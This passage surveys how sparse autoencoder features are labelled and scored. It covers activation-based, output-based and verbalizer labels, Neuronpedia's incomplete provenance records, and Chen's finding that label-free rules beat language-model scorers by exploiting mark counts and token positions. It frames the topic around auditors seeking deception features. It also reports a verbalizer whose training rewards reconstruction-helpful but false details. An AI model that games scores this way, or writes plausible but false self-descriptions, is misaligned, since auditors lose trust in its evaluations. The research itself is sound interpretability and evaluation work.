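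An auditor who relies on this label could raise false alarms and miss lies, even though every step in the recipe was done carefully and the label fits every passage the explainer saw.

A mixed feature can end up with the same kind of label. For example, a feature might be active both on forged signatures and on steel parts "fabricated" in a workshop. If four of five passages are about forgery, an explainer that is allowed to ignore uninformative examples may ignore the one about steel and write "forgery and fraud". The feature will then look alarming when a model reads an engineering report about fabricated parts.

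Mixed features may be very common, and an explainer can't write an accurate short label for passages that have no shared pattern. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. These were the researchers' own judgements about one dictionary, and results may be better for others.

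### Labels from effects and contrasts

One alternative is to look at what a feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to do this. The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes the feature's direction v and computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the table of weights that turns the model's last activations into one number for each token in its vocabulary. The result w therefore has one number per token, and a high number means that the feature makes that token more likely. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label from them.

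In the other method, TokenChange, the researchers run 32 random prompts through the model while holding the feature at a high value, and measure how much the model's output score for each token changes on average. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

These methods can reveal things that the passages don't. One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it pushed the model towards words about war. Together, the two results suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only one result, such as "business competition" or "war", would be misleading.

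Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods on thousands of features. Labels from top-activating passages were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, while output-based labels were better at identifying the text the model writes under steering. The gaps were often large, reaching 15% to 30%. Combining all three methods gave the best results overall. On Gemma 2, combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%.

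Paulo and colleagues found a similar case, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, though the text that activates it is hard to describe simply. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies the idea to models that process images. The researchers feed the model an empty image, amplify one feature of its vision component, and ask the model what it sees.

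An output-based label gives an auditor evidence about a feature's effects, which a label made only from passages lacks. It still wouldn't settle whether the feature represents deception. The hiding feature above might promote "secret" and "behind", and the motive for hiding would be just as unclear.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe another method, which gives the explainer ten random phrases on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not, and asks it to name what is present only in the active ones. The random sample draws on the feature's whole range of activity, and the contrast discourages labels that would fit any text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues reused existing labels for much of their work, but when comparing the outputs of different models they relabelled the top 200 features to reduce the effect of bad labels.

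How much the contrast helps depends on the inactive phrases. Most random phrases have nothing to do with hiding or lying, so they wouldn't rule out either "hiding" or "deception" as the label. To tell which label fits, the explainer would need passages in which someone lies without hiding anything and the feature stays inactive. Paulo and colleagues make a related point about scoring, which is that random inactive passages seldom contain the word that activates a feature, so they can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

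### Reading the direction itself

A model can also describe a feature without seeing any passages. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the model's activation at "X" with a scaled copy of the feature's decoder direction. The model then answered as if the feature were a word.

The results depended heavily on the multiplier. The model gave contradictory answers when the multiplier was too low and generic ones when it was too high, such as a definition of a word or phrase that refers to something specific. The method also had trouble with spelling features. One that was active on words starting with "Char" produced definitions related to charity and charm.

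The researchers compared these descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels and examined 100 cases in which an automated judge had found a disagreement. By their stricter standard, both were correct in 29 cases, only the Neuronpedia label in 21, and only the new description in 20. The comparison favored the new method, because GPT-3.5 had written the Neuronpedia labels from a few passages.

SAEVerbalizer, which Meng and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a model for this task. They add the feature's direction to the model's activations at the last few tokens of a fixed prompt:

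h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the original activation, v is the decoder direction scaled to length one, n is the average size of the activations at those tokens, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the model completes it. The researchers train the model so that its completions match existing labels, adjusting only the parts after the point where they add the direction.

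Those labels come from Neuronpedia. The researchers had another model discard features with inconsistent passages or vague labels, then trained their best version on 48,000 of the remaining pairs. On 1,000 new features that passed the same filter, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% before training. Agreement reached 80.5% on a more strictly selected set of features from the start of the dictionary, where clear features are more common.

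This measure of agreement is lenient because the judge accepts two labels if one is broader than the other or if they are strongly associated. It could count "deception" as a match for "hiding something". The researchers also warn that the trained model may inherit errors from the labels it learned from. The new method avoids running a corpus through the model for every new dictionary, but it isn't an independent check on the older method. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar system, built to address hallucination and over-generalisation in existing labels.

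### Natural language autoencoders

The verbalizers in Anthropic's recent audits describe everything the model represents at one token, whereas a feature label describes a single component across many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a text z. The activation reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild the activation, giving AR(z). Training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

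‖h − AR(z)‖²

Unlike the features of an SAE, the intermediate step here is already text, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

Both models need training, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer tries different descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately. A penalty helps keep the descriptions readable.

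The researchers score each reconstruction by the share of the variation in the activations that it captures. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description that leads to a good reconstruction can still contain false statements, because training rewards text that helps the reconstructor whether or not it is accurate. Given a passage about a dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might name a king who isn't mentioned in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details are often false, though the general theme is usually right.

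The researchers did find independent support for some descriptions. Before Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme with "rabbit", the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words in that text, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. Steering with it changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

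In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried to label SAE features with a verbalizer by giving it a feature's direction in place of an activation. Some of the descriptions matched the passages that most strongly activated the feature. The verbalizer had been trained only on whole activations, and Lin and Chanin called the attempt "super unscientific" and said they had no idea why it sometimes worked. The method is appealing because it requires fewer resources and fewer arbitrary choices about prompts and passages.

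A small informal experiment has since compared ordinary labels with labels made using a verbalizer. It covered 40 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the ordinary labels from each feature's five strongest passages. It wrote the other labels from the verbalizer's descriptions of the activation at the strongest token in each of those passages.

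Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each label to pick the feature's next ten strongest passages from a mixture that included passages on which other features were active. Its average accuracy was close to chance with both kinds of label. Another benchmark compared the meanings of the labels and the passages, and about 40% of the labels were closer to the wrong passages than to the right ones.

The experimenter concluded that either the labels or the benchmarks were faulty, but 40 features are too few to determine which. One example suggests that the problem may also lie in the features themselves. The ordinary label for feature 62551 was about Redbubble, a website that sells printed products, and the verbalizer-based label was about guides to selling online. The three passages that activated the feature most strongly mentioned Redbubble, but the fourth seemed to come from a honey shop, the seventh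 was a software release note, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. Neither label covers all of these passages, and it is hard to think of a short one that would. Meng and colleagues found the same problem in most of the features they inspected from another layer of the same model.

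## Who labels features on shared platforms, and what is recorded?

Neuronpedia began as a game in which people wrote the labels, but language models now write nearly all of them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in the summer of 2023 with the neurons of GPT-2 Small, which GPT-4 had already labelled. On Manifund, a fundraising website, Lin wrote that these labels "aren't great", so the site was asking people for help.

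### The Neuronpedia game

The game showed a player one neuron at a time and the passages that activated it most strongly. The player could vote for an existing label or write a new one. A language model then used the new label to predict the neuron's activity on known passages, and the player received a score for how close the predictions were. Each score cost Lin about 24 cents, so players could submit only three new labels a day at first, and later ten.

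Some players soon reported that they had voted by accident when they clicked on a label, so Lin added a message asking them to confirm their first vote. Others worried about confirmation bias because they saw other people's labels before thinking of their own. One player avoided looking at the suggestions.

Lin agreed that this was a risk but wanted to discourage duplicate labels, which can split the vote. Suppose seven players think a neuron responds to bananas and five think it responds to cherries. If four vote for "banana" and three for "bananas", "cherry" wins with five votes. Players who thought none of the labels fitted could skip the neuron, but the skip didn't show their reason.

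By the end of the trial period, players had written more than 3,000 labels and cast only about 500 votes, or one for every six labels. A later version rewarded players for checking each other's labels, but Lin hadn't yet connected those checks to the scores.

Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players eventually wrote more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This is weak evidence that people were better at the task, because players could see existing labels and skip difficult neurons, and the score often rewarded the wrong label. In Lin's example, a neuron is active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best label would mention the colour, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

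Lin ended the game in early 2024 because it helped with only one part of one research question. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explained that the site would now host SAEs and tools for researchers who study them.

### Are human labels better?

Other comparisons between people and models have given mixed results. Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that people wrote better labels than GPT-4, although both scored poorly. A year later, EleutherAI found that labels from people and models were similar, but a single researcher wrote all the human labels. That researcher labelled 35 features and the models labelled 350, so the human average is much less certain. EleutherAI also pointed out that people don't necessarily write labels to get high scores, and that the labels they find useful may need a different kind of test.

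The research organisation Transluce has a system that writes several descriptions of a neuron and chooses one with a scorer trained to stand in for a human judge. Transluce used it to describe all 458,752 neurons in one part of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for a little under five cents each.

None of this gives an auditor a good reason to trust a label just because a person wrote it. The evidence that person looked at probably matters more. Someone who tests a feature on fifty new sentences learns things about it that they wouldn't learn from reading the five passages that activate it most strongly, but they could easily write the same label either way.

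Human labels are also now a tiny share of the total. By March 2025, Neuronpedia had more than 50 million labels, about 5,000 times as many as the players wrote. Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the front page of its documentation, mentions 8.6 million neurons with explanations "from community researchers". A researcher who contributes labels may have run an explainer on a large number of neurons rather than studying them one by one.

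### What a feature page shows

The Neuronpedia page for feature 29326 in a dictionary for layer 10 of GPT-2 Small is typical. The feature's label is "detailed descriptions and references to instructional or supplemental materials". The text below the label gives the recipe (oai_token-act-pair), the explainer (GPT-4o mini), and the words "Triggered by @bot".

Further down, the page identifies the file that contains the SAE and the place in the model where the SAE reads activations. The dictionary has 32,768 features. Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from the OpenWebText corpus, a collection of web pages. The comment section is empty.

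This is enough for a rough check of the label. The output tokens the feature most promotes include "instructions", "diagrams" and "screenshots", which fit the label well. They are also fairly independent evidence, because the explainer's input doesn't include them in this recipe.

The "Triggered by" field names the account that requested the label. Visitors can choose a recipe and an explainer on the feature's page and press "Generate", and the explainer then writes the label. The account name therefore doesn't show who wrote the label or whether anyone read it afterwards. Some labels have no account name.

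A dictionary's name can also mislead readers about where its labels came from. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, EleutherAI and several independent researchers. A user of the site may have requested the label on a Google DeepMind feature from an OpenAI model, but a reader might take it for Google DeepMind's own interpretation.

An older guide, Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, explains that users can also vote for labels, write their own, comment on a feature, and test it on any text. Some labels have a score of up to 100, and clicking the score shows how the scorer arrived at it.

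### One feature, several labels

Neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 wrote that the neuron responds to mentions of a specific NBA player and to sequences of repeated numerals or patterns like those in ASCII art. The neuron should be active on "Paris" if GPT-4 Turbo's label is right, but not if GPT-5's is.

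Both labels come from the same recipe, and both have the note "No Scores". GPT-5's label may describe a real pattern that GPT-4 Turbo's label leaves out, or a pattern that doesn't exist. The two models may also have received different passages, or someone may have changed the recipe's prompt in between. The page shows which account requested the GPT-5 label, but this doesn't help a reader decide between these explanations.

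Disagreements like this can matter a great deal to an audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represented what its user wanted, and finds that feature 73719 in layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B was active. One label on Neuronpedia is "user or my", which seems relevant. The other describes user identifiers in code or databases, such as "current_user.id". If the second label is right, the feature might be active whenever the model edits a login page, regardless of what the model represents about its user.

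In another case, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled feature 1536 in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small as being about reasons given for events, while GPT-4o mini labeled it as being about the term "explanation". Both labels are on Neuronpedia. A sentence such as "I was late because the train broke down" would distinguish between them, since it gives a reason without using that term.

Agreement between explainers is some evidence that a label is right, but weak evidence if they all saw the same passages. Two OpenAI models agreed that feature 5461 in a dictionary for Gemma 2B is about small and medium-sized businesses. Three OpenAI models used the same recipe to label feature 3553 of that dictionary, and their labels were economic agreements, geographical names and places. The passage that Neuronpedia displays with all three labels is part of a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, but none of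 the labels mentions journals or references.

Features with several labels aren't unusual, at least in the most studied dictionaries. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) collected 105 labels for 49 features of GPT-2 Small. Forty-three of the features had two labels, five had three and one had four. An auditor who quotes "the Neuronpedia label" for such a feature has picked one of several and should explain why.

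Most features have no scores on which to base that choice. Chen looked for stored runs of fuzzing, a common scoring method, and found them in large numbers for only one dictionary, which covers layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 12 of the first 1,200 features had such runs. Chen also searched 21 other dictionaries and 3,000 more Gemma features and found one run.

Neuronpedia pages can also lack the SAE's settings. The page for one feature of an early OpenAI dictionary has no label and shows the message "No Configuration Found" where the settings would be. The same message appears on the page for a Gemma 2 27B feature that has labels from two users. That page gives the location of the SAE file, so a reader could probably find the settings elsewhere.

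### Which version of the recipe?

A recipe's name is useful only if a reader can find out what the recipe was when the explainer used it. Programmers normally handle this by linking to a commit, which is a saved version of a project's code with its own identifier. The link leads to the same code years later.

Neuronpedia provides such links for some recipes. The pages for np_acts-logits-general and np_max-act each link to a particular line in a particular commit. For oai_token-act-pair, Neuronpedia links to the project as a whole and says that the recipe uses the default prompts "from the main branch", which is the current version of the code and changes whenever the programmers update it. The page for np_token-act-pair-logits summarises Lin's May 2025 changes but also links only to the project.

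Someone who follows the link for oai_token-act-pair will therefore find the current prompts, which may differ from the ones GPT-4 Turbo received when it labelled neuron 0. The old prompts may still be in the project's history. To find them, a researcher would need to know when the explainer wrote the label, but the pages described here don't show a date next to the label.

Even a link to a commit leaves some doubt about which code ran. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) explains that Neuronpedia has two implementations of np_max-act-logits, one in Python and one in TypeScript for the website. They are supposed to do the same thing, but if they ever differed, the recipe's name wouldn't show which one had produced a given label.

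Explainer names also vary in precision. Neuronpedia lists one as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620", which includes the version date, and another as "gpt-4o". OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o, so the second name doesn't identify the exact model.

A well-documented recipe can still produce a useless label. The recipe used to label feature 262094, in a set of transcoder features for Gemma 3 27B, had a link to a fixed commit, but the software accidentally saved a long passage of reasoning as the label. The passage breaks off mid-sentence, after "Let's reconsider".

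This failed label has a better record of its origins than most good labels, because it preserves much of what the explainer received. For an ordinary label, a reader would have to reconstruct that input, and the explainer's reasoning would be lost.

Neuronpedia can also change which label it shows by default while leaving the existing labels unchanged. In June 2025, Lin ran np_max-act-logits on layers 16 to 25 of a set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and made the results the default labels in the site's attribution graphs. One feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because in every passage the token after the one that most strongly activated the feature was "8". Another feature's label changed from a mix of locations, politics and code to "cities".

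These look like improvements, but Lin warned that the new recipe might miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, although no example had turned up so far. Deception is often such a pattern, since it depends on what the model learned earlier and what it says later. An audit that quotes a default label should therefore give the recipe and the date, because a reader may later find a different description for the same feature.

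### Edits, deletions and votes

Lin originally wanted Neuronpedia to be the Wikipedia of neurons. On Wikipedia, anyone can open an article's history to see who changed it and when, and to read earlier versions. Neuronpedia's guides and privacy policy don't describe such a history for labels.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) allows the site to publicly credit a user for a vote or a label. Users can change their usernames at any time, so the name next to a label may differ from the one an auditor first saw. They can also have their data deleted by sending an email, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this would remove their labels or only their names.

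Neuronpedia's database stores features, activations, explanations, users and lists, according to an April 2026 copy of the introduction to its code on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Neuronpedia therefore keeps labels and accounts, but it is unclear from the documentation whether it keeps the old text when a label changes, whether it marks deleted labels or erases them, and whether it records the date of each vote.

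Older records may be less complete than newer ones. Lin wrote that the database's structure had changed significantly from week to week before the site's code became public in March 2025, and promised to be more cautious and document changes better after that.

Even without a published history from Neuronpedia, auditors can save dated copies of feature labels, which would at least show what each label was when they relied on it. Inserting "/api/feature/" straight after the site's name in a feature's address returns the page's data in machine-readable form. According to *API and Exports*, Neuronpedia offers complete downloads for some SAEs, and researchers can request others by email, usually with an answer within 48 hours.

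Publishing that copy might be harder. Chen found no stated licence for Neuronpedia's data, and so plans to release only hashes of the passages. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Other researchers can use it to confirm that they have the same passage, but they can't read the passage from it.

### Rebuilding the stored scoring runs

Chen's reconstruction of old scoring runs is the most thorough test so far of what someone can recover from Neuronpedia's records. In a typical run on GPT-2 Small, the scorer received a label and 25 passages, 20 where the feature was active and five where it was inactive. Each passage had marks around some tokens, and the scorer had to decide whether those tokens fitted the label.

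Neuronpedia stored the scorer's answers but not the marks showing which words the scorer was judging, so a reader doesn't know what question each answer addressed. For example, if the label is "deception" and the passage is the invented sentence "He forged a signature on the steel contract", "yes" is a good answer if "forged" is marked but a bad one if "steel" is.

The marks can be recovered because the software placed them by fixed rules. In an active passage, it marked every token whose activation was at least 0.3 times the highest activation in the passage. Inactive passages have no activations to go by, so the software marked tokens at random positions. The number of tokens it marked in each inactive passage was the average count of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. Before choosing the positions, the software always reset its random number generator to the same starting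 value, 22, so anyone who runs the same code gets the same positions.

Chen still had to show that this was the right code. The software had also shuffled the passages into an order that depended on the starting value and the number of marks, and Neuronpedia had stored that order. To test the code, Chen ran it on all 2,030 stored runs in the study, with a stand-in for the language model, and it reproduced the stored order every time. When Chen changed the number of marks by one, the order matched in only 18% of runs.

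This evidence is convincing for the marks in the inactive passages but weaker for those in the active passages, because the 0.3 rule involves no randomness and leaves no trace in the order. For the active passages, Chen could check only that the marks agreed with the code. Chen also found that a rule that just counts the marks can outscore the language models, which makes the marks worth recovering.

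The exact version of the scoring code that Neuronpedia used is unknown. When its programmers built the scoring service in 2025, they specified where to find the code but not which commit to install, so the service used whatever version was current that day. They have since specified a commit. Its scoring code is identical to that in every version from February 2025 onwards, and an earlier version gave the same results on Chen's main sample. The missing information caused no problems in this case only because the scoring code had hardly changed.

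Neuronpedia says in the introduction to its code that it uses EleutherAI's delphi for scoring, but Chen found that it uses a modified copy of delphi's predecessor. Current delphi marks inactive passages by a different rule, so a researcher who relied on the description would have rebuilt a different test.

Chen also recalculated the scores from the stored answers. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepted and the share of inactive passages that it rejected. The result differed from the website's score in 112 of 1,001 runs. The website's scores averaged 0.845 and Chen's averaged 0.838.

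Neuronpedia also stores a note on whether the scorer was correct about each passage. In 172 of 25,011 cases, the note was inconsistent with the scorer's answer. Scores based on the notes averaged 0.821, so the same records give three slightly different averages. The gap can be larger for a single feature because, with only five inactive passages in a run, changing the result for one of them moves the score by 0.1.

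Some of the runs can no longer be repeated because Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had scored 500 of the 1,001, in June 2026. Chen tried Gemma 3 27B in its place, but the software couldn't read a quarter of its replies. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B, which had scored most of the others, are still available to download, but running it with the same prompts didn't reproduce its scores exactly. Chen got an average of 0.861, compared with 0.812 in the stored runs.

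Chen ran into a separate problem when recomputing the activations. Researchers often put a special start token before a text when they run it through a model, and this choice has a large effect on the activations. For the stored passages, the median correlation between Chen's activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.082 without the start token and 0.978 with it.

The cause was the first ordinary token in each passage. When no start token came before it, GPT-2's activations at that position were about 29 times as large as at a typical later position, and most of the SAE's total activity fell on that token. Leaving out that position was enough to raise the correlation to 0.985. The settings displayed for feature 29326 don't include the start token, so an auditor checking that feature on new text could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the stored data were wrong.

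The table shows how much of a label's history a reader can find on Neuronpedia. "Unclear" means that the documentation doesn't settle the question.

| Information | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Model, layer, dictionary and index number | Recorded | Part of the page's address |
| Text of the label | Recorded | Often several labels for one feature |
| Explainer | Recorded | Exact version given for some models only |
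| Account that requested the label | Partly recorded | Absent for some labels, and users can change their names |
| Name of the recipe | Recorded | Shown next to the label |
| Code and prompts behind the recipe | Partly recorded | Some recipes link to a commit, others only to the project |
| Corpus and number of passages | Recorded | Shown on the page |
| SAE settings | Partly recorded | "No Configuration Found" on some pages |
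| Passages the explainer received | Sometimes recoverable | Requires the original recipe and unchanged stored passages |
| Scorer's answers | Recorded | Only for the few features with stored runs |
| Tokens marked for the scorer | Recoverable | Chen rebuilt them from the code |
| Version of the scoring code originally used | Missing | Later versions give the same marks |
| Working copy of the scorer | Depends on the model | Llama 3.1 70B is available, Gemini 2.0 Flash is not |
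| Use of a start token | Recoverable | Chen found it by comparing activations |
| Date of the label | Missing from the page | Needed to find old prompts |
| Earlier versions and deleted labels | Unclear | No public history described |
| Individual votes and their dates | Unclear | Users can vote, and the site may credit them |
| Whether anyone checked the label | Missing | A request for a label is not a review |

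## How are labels scored, and can a score be earned without reading the label?

A label's score measures how well the scorer can use the label to predict where the feature is active. Chen rebuilt the missing marks in Neuronpedia's old scoring runs to find out how much the scores depend on the label. On those runs, a rule that only counts the marked tokens in each passage scores higher than the language models that were given the label. The models may still have relied on the label, though.

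### Three kinds of score

The oldest method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced together with machine-written labels. The scorer receives the label and some text, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The sums run over all the tokens in the test, and ā and p̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Scale doesn't matter, so a scorer that predicts half of every true activation still gets 1.

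Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for each token. Paulo and colleagues designed two cheaper methods in which a model answers yes-or-no questions. They estimate that simulation costs at least five times as much as either method, and about 30 times as much with commercial models that don't provide the probabilities needed for the faster version of simulation.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few whole passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In one example, the label is about the tight end position in American football. The scorer should accept a passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

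In fuzzing, each passage has marks around some tokens, and the scorer checks whether the marked tokens fit the label. It should accept the Gronkowski passage if the marks are around "tight end". It should reject a sentence on offensive line coaches if the marked word is "about", even though the topic is football.

The usual measure for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

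Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. In a run with 20 active passages and five inactive ones, a scorer that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as for guessing. Some papers, such as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), instead use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. Guessing again gives 0.5.

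A label can score well by one method and badly by another. Paulo and colleagues examined a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 in fuzzing, where the scorer could see that marked words such as "is needed" fitted the label. It scored only 0.43 in detection, because many passages contain such verbs and the label doesn't show which of them activate the feature. A label about web links scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of a link were active.

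A label that is much too broad can also score highly. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in every 1,000, always one in which someone forges a document. Its label is "deception", which fits that passage and nine others. A scorer that applied this label perfectly would accept the active passage and nine of the 999 inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy above 0.99. Yet the feature is inactive in nine out of ten passages about deception. If a scoring run included five random inactive passages, there would be about a 96% chance that none was about deception.

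Some measures are better than others at catching such errors. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by replacing the correct concept with one that was too narrow or too broad, which should lower the score. Only five passed both tests. Pearson correlation passed but failed on test sets that mix the most active passages with random ones, as the sets in the 2023 neuron study do. AUC failed too.

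Scores depend on the label, at least on average. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random labels, the median score fell from 0.76 to 0.51 for fuzzing, from 0.74 to 0.51 for detection, and from 0.29 to −0.02 for simulation. A comparison like this is a shuffled-label control if the random labels belong to other features. It shows that the scorer uses the label, but not how well someone could do on the same passages without one.

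### Counting the marks

To measure that, Chen uses explanation-free rules. These rules can use how the test items were built, including the positions of the marks and the order of the passages, but can't use the label or the text.

In Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, the number of marks in a passage is a strong cue for a rule of this kind. The software left weakly active tokens in the active passages unmarked because they fell below its 0.3 threshold, but it counted them when setting the number of marks in each inactive passage. The inactive passages therefore had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and every inactive passage in a run had the same number.

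EleutherAI had described a somewhat different design in 2024. Its software put the wrong marks in passages where the feature was active, and based the number of wrong marks on the average count of marked tokens. This would narrow the gap between the averages, but all the wrongly marked passages would still have the same number of marks. EleutherAI also reported that its scorer was very bad at spotting the wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard.

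Suppose a feature labelled "deception" has 20 active passages and five inactive ones. The active passages contain 52 active tokens, an average of 2.6 each, which the software rounds up to three. It then puts three marks in each inactive passage. The counting rule accepts a passage unless it has exactly three marks.

| Passages | Marks in each | Rule's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 active | 1 | Yes | 11 of 11 |
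| 8 active | 2 | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| 1 active | 3 | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5 inactive | 3 | No | 5 of 5 |

The rule accepts 19 of the 20 active passages and rejects all five inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½(0.95 + 1) = 0.975. A language model that accepted 17 active passages and rejected four inactive ones would score ½(0.85 + 0.8) = 0.825. If someone changed the label to "citrus fruit", the rule would still score 0.975.

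Real runs are similar. In one run for feature 24047 of GPT-2 Small, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so the counting rule got all 25 right. Across 1,001 runs for 500 random features, Chen found that the rule averaged 0.969, while the language models, which had read the labels, averaged 0.838.

That comparison favours the rule, because the rule is given the number of marks in the inactive passages and the language models weren't. Chen therefore tried rules that need only the marks. One accepts a passage if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. In the invented run, this gives the same answers as before. But if two more tokens in one of the two-mark passages had reached the threshold, that passage would have four marks and the rule would accept all five inactive passages, for a balanced accuracy of ½(0.95 + 0) = 0.475.

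Such cases are fairly uncommon in the GPT-2 runs, and the rule scored 0.905. But Chen had chosen the rule after looking at the data, so it might have fitted those runs by luck. Without changing the rule, Chen preregistered a test (wrote down in advance how to run and judge it) and tried the rule on 500 new features from the same dictionary. It scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A rule that accepts a passage if its marks form one unbroken stretch scored 0.913.

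The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is much more limited, with 27 runs on 12 features. When Chen supplied the number of marks, the counting rule scored 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, and did better in 24 of the 27 runs. Without that number, the rule based on the most heavily marked passage scored 0.837, but the uncertainty interval for its lead ran from −0.134 to 0.171, so it could easily be worse than the language models. The unbroken-stretch rule scored only 0.730.

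Newer software has a similar problem. The current version of delphi always marks the 25th token of an inactive 32-token passage, along with at least one other token. Chen reimplemented the procedure and found that only 4.3% of active passages had a mark on that token. Accepting every passage without a mark on the 25th token gave a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, avoids these cues because it uses detection, in which the passages have no marks.

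### The ninth token and the order of a file

Cropping gives scorers another cue. For GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia stores passages of 17 tokens centred on the token where the feature is most active, which puts the peak on the ninth token. In Chen's sample, 91.3% of active passages peaked there. A scorer could therefore do well in simulation without reading the label, by always predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others.

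Suppose 20 passages have an activation of 8 on the ninth token and 0 everywhere else, and five passages have no activation at all. A prediction of 8 on the ninth token of every passage and 0 everywhere else is wrong only on the ninth tokens of those five passages, and its correlation with the true activations is 0.89. On the real passages, the correlation averaged 0.732. Neuronpedia doesn't store simulation scores, so the token's position can't have inflated any score on the site, but it would affect the scores of a researcher who used the stored passages for simulation.

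The ninth token is also a cue in fuzzing. The marks in an active passage almost always include it, and those in an inactive passage almost never do. A rule that accepts any passage with a mark on the ninth token scored 0.979. That score is partly due to the software resetting its random number generator. If the marks in inactive passages had been in truly random positions, the rule would have averaged 0.880 and beaten the language models in only about half of the runs. In the Gemma runs, where passages have 127 tokens and the peak can be anywhere, the corresponding rule for the middle token scored 0.552, little better than guessing.

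In OpenAI's 2023 data, the test set for each neuron mixes passages that strongly activate it with random ones, and the file lists the five most activating passages first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, and Chen's predictions had the higher correlation for 287 of the neurons. GPT-4 didn't see the file order, so it couldn't have used it as a cue.

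File order can do this well because a simulation score combines two skills, telling which passages are active and telling which tokens within a passage are active. Chen separates them with this identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η_p²) + r_b η η_p

Here r_b is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted average activations, and r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting those averages. η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η_p² is the same share for the predictions.

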